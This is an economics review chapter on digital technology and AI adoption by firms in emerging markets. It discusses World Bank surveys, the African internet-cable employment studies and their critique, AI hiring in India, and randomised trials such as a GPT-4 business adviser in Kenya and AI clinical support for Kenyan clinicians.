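As in China, firms in other emerging markets often have a digital tool long before they rely on it. Most surveys don't distinguish having a tool from relying on it, because they record only whether a firm has a computer or an internet connection.

### Having a technology and relying on it

*Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) reports on a World Bank survey designed to measure this difference. Between 2019 and 2021, interviewers surveyed more than 13,000 establishments in Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Senegal, Vietnam, the Brazilian state of Ceará and two Indian states. They also surveyed establishments in two richer countries, South Korea and Poland, for comparison.

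The survey asked how each firm carries out particular tasks. Seven tasks, including accounting, purchasing, payment and quality control, are common to all firms. Others are specific to an industry, such as design in clothing. Industry experts ranked the ways of doing each task from 1 (most basic) to 5 (most advanced). Each firm received one score for the most advanced technology it had and another for the one it used most. A clothing maker that owns design software but draws most patterns by hand would score high on the first and low on the second.

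Even the best fifth of manufacturers in the developing countries are far from the frontier in the technologies they use most. In purchasing, marketing, sales and payment, many firms have advanced tools but mostly use simpler ones. Cirera and colleagues suggest that this is partly because such tools are of little use until customers and suppliers use them too. For example, a shop gains little from accepting online payment if its customers don't pay that way.

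Technology also varies more between tasks within a firm than between firms, and more between firms in one country than between countries. The most advanced tenth of firms do well in business administration but poorly in quality control, which is what the AI in the hypothetical casting factory does. Firms rarely skip a stage of technology, although many went straight to mobile phones without having landlines first. A foundry that inspects castings by eye and writes nothing down is therefore more likely to move to digital records next than to AI.

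Larger firms are more likely to have advanced technology. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in the State of Ceara in Brazil* (Comin, Cirera and colleagues, 2021) found wider technology gaps at smaller firms and especially wide gaps in the newest technologies, including robots and big data analysis. Poorer countries also have fewer firms that could adopt such technology. South Korea and Kenya have similar populations, but the most advanced fifth of South Korean firms outnumber all of Kenya's formal firms with five or more workers by almost two to one.

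Managers of firms with the least advanced technology tended to rate it too highly when the survey asked them to compare it with that of other firms in their country. Cirera and colleagues interpret this as a bias that discourages investment, since a manager who thinks the firm is ahead has little reason to upgrade. But random mistakes would produce much the same pattern, because a manager whose firm is in the bottom fifth can only err by rating it too highly. A better test would be to tell some managers their firm's true rank and see whether they then invest more.

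### Technology, management and productivity

In the survey, firms with more advanced technology have higher value added per worker, after controls for country, industry, size and whether the firm is formally registered. Cirera and colleagues don't claim that the technology causes the difference. They interviewed each firm about its technology only once, so they could not track changes within firms over time or estimate TFP reliably. Some of the difference may come from these firms having more equipment per worker.

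In their comparison of 44 regions, firms' technology scores vary more from task to task in more productive regions (a correlation of 0.76). Some variation is bound to appear as soon as a firm begins to modernise, because a firm that does everything in the most basic way scores 1 on every task. The correlation also partly reflects the difference between rich and poor countries, since eight of the regions are in South Korea. It therefore doesn't show that uneven technology is good for productivity.

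Better-managed firms, such as those that offer workers formal incentives or track more performance indicators, use more advanced technology. *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Vietnam* (Comin, Cirera and colleagues, 2021) also links adoption to good management and to exporting. Good management may explain part of the link between technology and productivity. These results don't show whether technology raises productivity more in well-managed firms. Testing that would require a product term for technology and management, like the one Zeng and colleagues used for AI and readiness in China.

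The pandemic offered a partial test, because the survey had already recorded the technology firms were using. Cirera and colleagues describe a 2022 study of firms in Brazil, Senegal and Vietnam, which found that the change in sales during the pandemic was 3.8 percentage points better for firms whose technology had been one standard deviation more advanced beforehand. The most advanced fifth of firms did almost 14 points better than the least advanced fifth.

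Firms that scored one point higher on the five-point scale were also 17 percentage points more likely to start using digital tools or use them more during the pandemic, but this explained only a small part of their advantage in sales. Most of the advantage came directly from the technology they already had, perhaps because they could plan production better or move staff to home working sooner. Technology was measured before the shock, so good pandemic sales can't have paid for it. However, the higher-scoring firms may also have had more cash or better managers, and the outcome is sales, not productivity.

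### Fast internet arrives in Africa

When an outside event brings technology to some places before others, researchers can separate the technology's effect from that of good management. Ten undersea cables reached Africa between 2009 and 2012, replacing slow satellite links and older cables. *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (Hjort and Poulsen, 2019) uses the new cables' arrival as a natural experiment. Large engineering projects often run late, so a local boom is unlikely to explain the exact year a cable landed.

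Within each country, places close to the national fibre-optic lines should have gained the most. Hjort and Poulsen therefore compared the change in employment within about 560 metres of a line with the change in places 560 metres to 11 kilometres away. They found large increases in employment near the lines, mostly in skilled occupations, although less-educated workers gained too. Ethiopian manufacturers near the lines employed 17–25% more people, depending on the version of the regression. Firm records also pointed to more new firms, higher productivity and more exporting.

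Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of the results from the published files. This confirms most of the calculations but does little to test the design. Roodman (2024) criticises the design in detail in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, a comment on the original article.

Roodman's main objection is that 560 metres is too narrow. In 2012, Africa had 51 million wireless broadband subscriptions and only 2 million wired ones. The location data are also too coarse for such a narrow band. To protect respondents' privacy, one of the surveys shifts the coordinates of urban respondents by up to 2 kilometres and those of most rural respondents by up to 5. In another, the "connected" group had less 3G coverage in 2014 (52%) than the comparison group (69%).

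Roodman therefore compared places within about 11 kilometres of the network with places 11 to 22 kilometres away, which matched actual coverage much better. He measured distance first from the fibre lines and then from the network's junctions, because a line can pass through a town without serving it. He also corrected data errors, including one that had left out about half of the respondents in the Demographic and Health Surveys, the largest group of surveys. The table shows the estimated effect on the share of people in work, in percentage points.

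| Survey | Hjort and Poulsen | Roodman, distance from lines | Roodman, distance from junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and Health Surveys (eight countries) | +4.6 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Afrobarometer | +7.7 | +3.8 | −2.6 |
| South African labour force survey | +2.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Weighted average | +3.6 | +0.4 | +0.5 |

The margins of error on the revised averages run from roughly −1 to +2 points, so the results are compatible with no effect or a modest one. The Demographic and Health Surveys still suggest a gain, but they took place almost nine years apart on average, and in that time places near the network could have grown faster for many reasons besides the internet.

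The evidence on firms also weakened. For Ethiopian manufacturers, the estimated effect on employment fell to between −9% and +4%, with standard errors of 10 to 15 points. But this retest is weak because the wider zones take in almost every manufacturer. The comparison group has only 4 observations when Roodman measures distance from the lines and 178 when he measures it from junctions, while the treated group has about 3,000. The retest shows that the Ethiopian result depends on where the boundary lies, but it can't show that the internet had no effect on these firms.

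The results from a second set of firm data, collected in World Bank surveys in several countries, turned out to depend entirely on Nigeria, where the records give only the state in which a firm is located. Hjort and Poulsen had already given these results less weight. They had also found that light at night, which researchers use as a sign of economic activity, was 2–3% higher near the lines. Roodman attributes most of that increase to a change of satellite between 2009 and 2010.

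After Roodman corrected the locations, he no longer found in the full sample that internet speeds rose more near the network than farther away. He has little doubt that the cables brought faster internet to Africa. But if speeds rose about equally in both zones, comparing them would show no effect on employment even if the internet had created many jobs. His results therefore remove much of the evidence for a large effect, but they do not show that the true effect is small.

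Even a reliable estimate of employment would not settle the question of productivity. Access also doesn't guarantee use. Cirera and colleagues found that firms in Senegal near an internet junction were more likely to be online. Better internet service was associated with having more advanced tools for general tasks such as accounting, but not with using those tools most often. It was also not associated with more advanced technology for industry-specific tasks.

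### AI and hiring in India

The most detailed observational evidence on AI outside China comes from Indian job advertisements. *AI, firms and wages*, a 2021 draft by Copestake, Pople and Stapleton, analyses about 15.5 million advertisements for service jobs posted from 2010 to 2019 on India's largest jobs website. It classes advertisements that mention a term such as "machine learning" or "computer vision" as AI-related, and uses demand for these skills as a sign that a firm is adopting AI. Unlike most collections of job advertisements, this one includes the pay offered for every job.

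AI-related posts rose from 0.37% of vacancies in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019. They offered 13–17% higher pay than other posts in the same firm, region and occupation. Most were at the largest firms and in a few cities, including Bangalore, Mumbai and Hyderabad. After one firm advertised for AI skills, others in the same industry and region became more likely to do so. A later version of the study, *AI and Services-Led Growth* by Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, also attributes the increase in AI-related posts to the largest firms and high-tech clusters.

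To estimate what AI does to other hiring, the 2021 draft uses an instrumental variable built in three steps:

1. For each occupation, take a score that measures how far its tasks overlap with those that AI patents describe.
2. Average these scores across the occupations each establishment was hiring for at the start of the period.
3. Use the average to predict how much the establishment's demand for AI skills grew between 2010–2012 and 2017–2019.

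An insurance office that mostly hired claims clerks would be more exposed than a hotel that mostly hired cooks. The researchers excluded IT and education, where firms are more likely to produce AI than merely use it. They found that 1% faster growth in AI vacancies reduced growth in non-AI vacancies by 3.61 percentage points and growth in their median offered pay by 2.6 points.

These effects are too large to take literally. Suppose an establishment posts 10,000 vacancies, 100 of them for AI specialists. One more AI vacancy is an increase of 1%, and the estimate implies about 360 fewer vacancies of other kinds. A drop that large is hard to believe, even if a single specialist can install a system that changes the work of a whole department, or if the AI vacancy is a sign that the firm is also buying AI from suppliers.

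More likely, the instrument picks up changes other than AI. Fixing the mix of occupations at the start prevents later hiring from influencing the exposure score, but ordinary software also threatens the jobs of claims clerks. If it reduced hiring in exposed offices, the reduction would appear as an effect of AI. Exposed firms may also have moved their recruitment to other websites. The team was still revising *AI and Services-Led Growth* when it presented the study at the International Monetary Fund in October 2024.

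The study has no data on output, so it can't show whether AI made these firms more productive. Fewer vacancies also don't necessarily mean layoffs. In the World Bank's technology survey, 84% of firms in six countries said they kept the same number of workers after acquiring new machines or software, 12% hired more and 4% cut staff. That question covered all kinds of technology, and the answers exclude firms that had closed.

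More recent data suggest that AI is affecting younger workers most. Slides by the World Bank (2026) describe rapid AI adoption in South Asia's outsourcing industry, alongside job losses among younger workers with upper-middle skills and a surge in exports. Higher exports with fewer workers would be consistent with higher productivity, though stronger foreign demand could also have raised exports.

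### AI use by country income level

People in poorer countries use AI far less, even when they are online. In April 2025, 24% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025*. The share was 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries. The upper-middle-income figure probably understates AI use, because that group includes China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT and people use Chinese chatbots instead.

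Middle-income countries still account for a lot of use because so many people live there. They generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam, according to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Among countries with similar incomes and internet access, use is higher where broadband is faster, more people speak English and more people work in offices.

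AI use by individuals is weak evidence of use by firms. Around 2023, 13% of firms in Brazil used AI, compared with 7% in Colombia, 6% in Türkiye and an average of 8% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The World Bank also cites a 2023 IBM survey in which nearly 60% of firms in India and 47% in Latin America said they had deployed AI. But IBM surveyed companies with more than 1,000 employees, so its figures can't be compared with Brazil's 13%.

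AI-related posts rose from 2.9% of South Asian job listings in January 2023 to 6.5% in March 2025, according to the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* Yet middle-income countries as a group are far behind rich ones. In the first half of 2025, the proportion of online vacancies mentioning AI skills was over five times as large in rich countries, according to World Bank figures reported in Business Today's *India's white-collar workforce faces a different AI risk* (2026).

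India is an exception among middle-income countries. Indeed Hiring Lab (2025), the research arm of a recruitment website, ranks it second to Singapore among the countries it covers for the share of job advertisements that mention generative AI. In September 2025, 39% of Indian advertisements for data and analytics jobs and 23% of those for software developers mentioned AI of any kind. People in these jobs build AI systems, often for foreign clients, so the figures don't show that ordinary Indian firms use AI widely.

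Firms that want to build their own systems also have to compete for staff with employers abroad. According to the World Bank, an AI engineer earns about $30,000 a year in Latin America and $150,000 in the United States. The pay gap affects firms that rent finished tools much less.

### Digital policy outside China

China's programmes often select particular industries, cities or firms and give them money, credit or official recognition. Many governments elsewhere have relied more on rules and shared systems that cover almost everyone. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, for example, require firms to issue electronic invoices, which go to the tax authority. India's UPI and Brazil's Pix are instant-payment systems that even a street trader can use.

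A rule that covers every firm above a certain size avoids one weakness of China's pilot programmes, which is that officials choose firms that are already advanced. If a government requires electronic invoices only from firms with sales above a threshold, researchers can compare firms just above the threshold with those just below it, as long as firms don't hold down their sales to avoid the rule.

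Electronic invoicing creates a different problem, because it makes sales harder to hide from the tax authority. Suppose a shop sells goods worth 10 million pesos a year but declares only 8 million. Once it has to issue electronic invoices, it declares 9 million. Its recorded revenue per worker rises by 12.5%, although its actual sales have not changed. In a study that uses tax records, this could easily look like a productivity gain.

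Public support for digital payment systems has a stronger economic justification than a subsidy for one factory's cameras. Digital payment becomes more useful to customers as more shops accept it, and to shops as more customers use it. Neither group considers this benefit to the other, so both may adopt too slowly without public support. But when a system reaches the whole country at once, its effect on productivity is hard to measure because there is no untreated group for comparison.

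Subsidies for small firms' software are closer to Chinese practice. Cirera and colleagues suggest vouchers for ready-made digital tools, loans through commercial banks, and advisers who help firms choose and install technology. They caution that loans may not help firms that lack the skills to use what they buy. They also cite a 2021 review of technology-adoption programmes, which found "mixed, at best" effects on both adoption and firm performance.

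Comin and colleagues found that firms in both Ceará and Vietnam were largely unaware of public support for upgrading their technology. If few eligible firms use a software voucher, average productivity among them will barely rise, however good the software is. China's programmes may be better at getting firms to take part, because local officials have targets to meet and seek firms out. But a firm that adopts technology to please an official has less reason to make it work than one that adopts it because its competitors have. In the World Bank's survey, competition was the most common reason firms gave for upgrading.

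## Randomised trials with small firms in other emerging markets

The main randomised trial of AI with businesses outside China, held in Kenya in 2023, found that AI advice hurt the weaker half of the businesses. Trials with farmers, clinicians and manufacturers help explain why useful advice or equipment can fail to raise output.

### An AI adviser on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 Kenyan business owners through Facebook advertisements that mentioned neither AI nor training. The typical participant was 26, had a college degree and had run a business for a year. The businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés, and their monthly profits averaged about 19,550 shillings (roughly $120).

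A lottery gave 322 of the owners free access to an AI adviser on WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in March 2023, with instructions to suit its advice to Kenyan firms with little money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and owners could type a number to learn more about one of them. The other 318 owners received links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Hardly any of them seem to have used the guides, but because both groups received something, owners with the adviser were less likely to report better results just for having been given something.

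Owners reported their revenue and profit for the past week and month, three times before the lottery and four times in the roughly two months after it. Otis and colleagues combined the four figures into one index and split the owners at the index's pre-trial median. The table shows the 2024 estimates in standard deviations. The p-values, corrected for the number of tests, come from the appendix to the paper's final version.

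| Group | Effect of access | 95% confidence interval | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to +0.16 | 0.32 |
| Low performers | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 0.02 |
| High performers | +0.19 | −0.02 to +0.38 | 0.09 |
| Gap between high and low | +0.27 | +0.06 to +0.48 | 0.02 |

In the final version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, low performers did nearly 10% worse with the adviser and high performers "may have benefited by over 15%". In monthly profit, 0.09 standard deviations is about 2,500 shillings, or 10% of the average for the whole comparison group. Low performers presumably earned less than that average, so their loss could be more than 10% of what they earned.

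The trial doesn't show that the adviser had no effect on average. Converted to monthly profit, the confidence interval runs from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 17%. Many owners in the comparison group could also get similar advice elsewhere, since 38% of them already used ChatGPT at least once a week. (The researchers' article for managers, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, reports that 80% of participants had never used generative AI, which contradicts the study's own table.)

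### Whether the split could be chance

In August 2023, before they had any results, Otis and colleagues guarded against chance findings by registering plans to split the sample by past performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. Only the split by past performance showed a difference in the adviser's effect. If the adviser had affected everyone equally, there would be about a 3% chance of at least one of three independent splits showing a gap this statistically significant.

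The trial provides stronger evidence that AI hurt low performers than that it helped high performers, although the gain has attracted at least as much attention as the loss. The estimated gain is not significant at the 5% level and has shrunk from just over 20% in the earliest version of the paper by Otis and colleagues. The estimated loss has stayed between 8% and 10%.

One of the registered measures gave weaker results. It used a transformation close to a logarithm, which compares proportional changes instead of changes in shillings. Otis and colleagues set this measure aside because it gives enormous weight to businesses that report zero revenue or profit. That is a good reason, but the finding still depends partly on how one measures performance.

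They also used machine learning to predict which owners would gain most from the adviser. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points higher in the half with larger predicted gains than in the other half. This supports the registered result but can't replace a second trial, because it uses the same 640 people.

### What owners did with the advice

The two groups used the adviser in much the same way. Among owners who used it, the median low performer sent nine messages and the median high performer eight. Otis and colleagues trained a program to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was a high or low performer, and it did no better than chance. The same was true when they gave it the adviser's answers.

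They conclude that the groups differed in which suggestions they acted on. In the comparison group, 41% of low performers mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. Access to the adviser raised that share by 12 percentage points among low performers and had no significant effect among high performers. High performers with the adviser described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power during blackouts.

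Two conversations in the appendix show the difficulty. A milk seller in the weaker half asked what else to sell, chose dairy products from a list of five ideas, and later reported that there was no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The owner of a fast-food stall in the stronger half argued with the adviser instead, objecting that new dishes would cost more to make and that customers on low incomes might not pay for them.

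A calculation with invented numbers shows how much selection could matter. Suppose the adviser makes ten suggestions, of which three would each raise profit by 10% and seven would each lower it by 5%. Each owner tries two:

- An owner who picks a good suggestion 70% of the time expects to gain 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5) = 11%.
- An owner who picks at random expects to lose 2 × (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5), or 1%.
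- An owner who picks a good suggestion 10% of the time expects to lose 2 × (0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5), or 7%.

With these numbers, poor judgment alone causes only a small loss. Owners would lose as much as the Kenyan low performers did only if they tended to choose bad suggestions over good ones, perhaps because cutting a price is easier than finding a new product.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the split itself. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues attributed the same results to low performers asking for help with harder tasks, but they replaced that explanation after further analysis of the messages. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and the seven survey measures they had registered to test for mechanisms, such as management practices and innovation, showed no consistent pattern.

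High performers without the adviser mentioned discounts and advertising 55% of the time, slightly more than low performers with it (53%), so these tactics can't be bad for Kenyan businesses in general. If they lowered profits at weaker businesses, either they suit those businesses less well or weaker owners carry them out badly. The study doesn't show that the owners who cut prices were the ones whose profits fell.

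### AI and digital advice for clinicians and farmers

Kenyan clinicians, by contrast, often failed to follow good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to keep patient records with or without an AI that checked their decisions. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

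Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Officers with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, so there is no sign that officers with AI treated more patients in a day.

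An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely sound. The officers fully followed only 20% of the warnings and ignored 23%, and the panel considered most of their decisions about whether to follow them unjustified.

Digital advice can raise output when it is simple and timely. In *The impact of digital agricultural extension service*, Cole, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) randomised the rollout of a phone-based service among 13,675 rice farmers in eastern India. Farmers with access knew more about recommended practices, used them more and had modestly higher yields. The gains were concentrated in areas hit by certain kinds of bad weather, where harvests rose by up to 9% and severe crop losses fell by up to 21%. Satellite measures of vegetation supported the main survey results, so it is unlikely that the gains reflect farmers exaggerating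 their harvests.

*Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) tested whether tailored advice helps farmers more than generic advice, which may be what harmed the Kenyan businesses. The trial covered 257 villages in India and Kenya over three growing seasons. In half of the villages, farmers sent photographs of their crops to agronomists and received personal advice. In the other half, they received general messages. Personal advice had no significant effect on yields, crop damage or income, and farmers didn't find it more relevant than the general messages. Farmers who read more of their messages, of either kind, tended to know more, but they may have been keener to begin with.

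Human experts wrote this advice, so the trial doesn't test AI directly. A trial under way in 600 Kenyan villages until March 2027 will test AI directly, using a chatbot for farmers called Farmer.Chat, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*. Two other trials come closer to the work of Otis and colleagues, but neither has published results. In *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, Anderson (2026) describes a trial of an AI mentor for entrepreneurs in Kampala. A pilot in Tanzania tests voice training and a voice chatbot with 1,200 business owners, according to IPA, a research organisation that runs trials in poor countries.

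### Why firms leave useful technology unused

A firm's owner may want a technology that its workers have good reason to resist. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, by Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, reports a trial with football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan. The researchers invented a die (a metal cutting tool) that wasted less of the material used to make footballs, and gave it to a random subset of the city's firms. Almost every firm stood to gain, but after 15 months few were using it.

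IGC's *Organisational barriers to technology adoption*, a policy brief on the trial, puts the savings at about 2% of unit costs. J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary covering 132 firms, reports an average profit margin of 8%. At that margin, a ball that sells for 100 rupees costs 92 to make, so a 2% saving raises profit from 8 rupees to 9.84, or by almost a quarter.

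But most firms paid their cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed the cutters down at first. Workers resisted it because a cutter who produced 10% fewer pieces a day would lose 10% of the day's pay, while the owner kept the savings on material.

Atkin and colleagues tested this explanation with a second lottery among the firms that had received the die. In each chosen firm, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's wages for showing the owner that they could use the die properly. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly increased adoption. This is stronger evidence of a mechanism than the Kenyan text analysis, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the effect on adoption.

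AI could meet the same resistance. In the hypothetical casting factory, an inspector who earns a bonus for each casting passed has no reason to help a camera find more cracks. A manager who sees the rejected castings in a weekly report may conclude that the camera is faulty.

Owners sometimes don't know that a practice would help them. In a trial published in 2013, Bloom and colleagues gave a random group of textile plants near Mumbai several months of free consulting on basic management, such as recording defects, maintaining machines and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. Many owners had not heard of these practices or had doubted they would be profitable. When the researchers returned about eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still better managed than the comparison plants.

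The consultants worked inside the plants for months and helped put each change into practice, whereas the Kenyan adviser gave owners a list of suggestions to carry out themselves. David Holtz, who co-wrote the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that the adviser costs only a few dollars per participant and that human coaches might help owners use it well. Adding coaches would reduce the adviser's cost advantage.

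### Advice and ready-made tools

AI hurt the weaker half of business owners in Kenya but helped the smallest sellers most on a Chinese shopping platform. This difference needs explaining because the two groups are more alike than their labels suggest. Otis and colleagues ranked owners by revenue and profit in shillings, so their "low performers" were largely the smaller businesses.

The most likely reason is that much of the platform's AI did tasks for sellers, while the Kenyan adviser only gave advice. A seller who can't write a good product title gets a usable one and can immediately see whether it fits the product. An owner who reads "diversify your product range" still has to choose the product, find a supplier and set a price, and may not discover a mistake until the money is spent. Other evidence from online retail fits this explanation. The experiments in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*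 (2025) mostly found gains or no clear effect, and their AI worked largely in the background, so there was little advice to judge. On Taobao, where the AI drafted replies that customer-service agents could send, Ni and colleagues found that weaker agents benefited most and some of the best did worse.

The platform's AI could also use sellers' own records, while the Kenyan adviser had only owners' typed questions, which averaged about 14 words.

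Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers studied the two tools. The Chinese sellers chose to adopt the AI, while the Kenyan lottery gave access to people who had never asked for it. The main Chinese estimates are also for sales, which a seller can raise by cutting prices even if profit falls.

The two kinds of tool overlap, because the Chinese platform also suggested products and suppliers. A single trial could separate the explanations by randomly giving some small firms an AI adviser, others a tool that writes their listings or keeps their accounts, and the rest neither. If weak firms did worse with the adviser and better with the other tool, the need for judgment would probably explain the difference. AI agents would be worth testing in a fourth group, because they could carry out a plan for the owner, who would still have to choose it.

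### Competitors, later years and large firms

Otis and colleagues' participants lived all over Kenya and so rarely competed with one another. This limited the effect of one group on the other's results, but it also means the trial would not detect any losses at competitors outside it. The researchers add that if most businesses had such an adviser, their practices might converge and price competition could reduce profits, or good ideas might spread and help everyone.

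The follow-up also lasted only ten weeks, which is long enough to change a price, but a new product may lose money for months before it turns a profit. The low performers' losses could be the start of a J-curve, though nothing in the data suggests a recovery, and a business with $100 of monthly profit may fail before one comes. The surveys also don't measure productivity, because they don't relate output to the owner's hours, stock and equipment.

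Larger firms are harder to study with randomised trials. The Indian textile trial included only 17 firms, because months of consulting in each plant are expensive, and the researchers compensated by measuring every plant repeatedly. Those firms had a few hundred workers each, while a listed manufacturer may have thousands, with several layers of managers between the person who buys an AI system and the people who use it. The Pakistani result suggests that conflicts of interest between those layers could matter even more in listed manufacturers, but no randomised trial has tested this.
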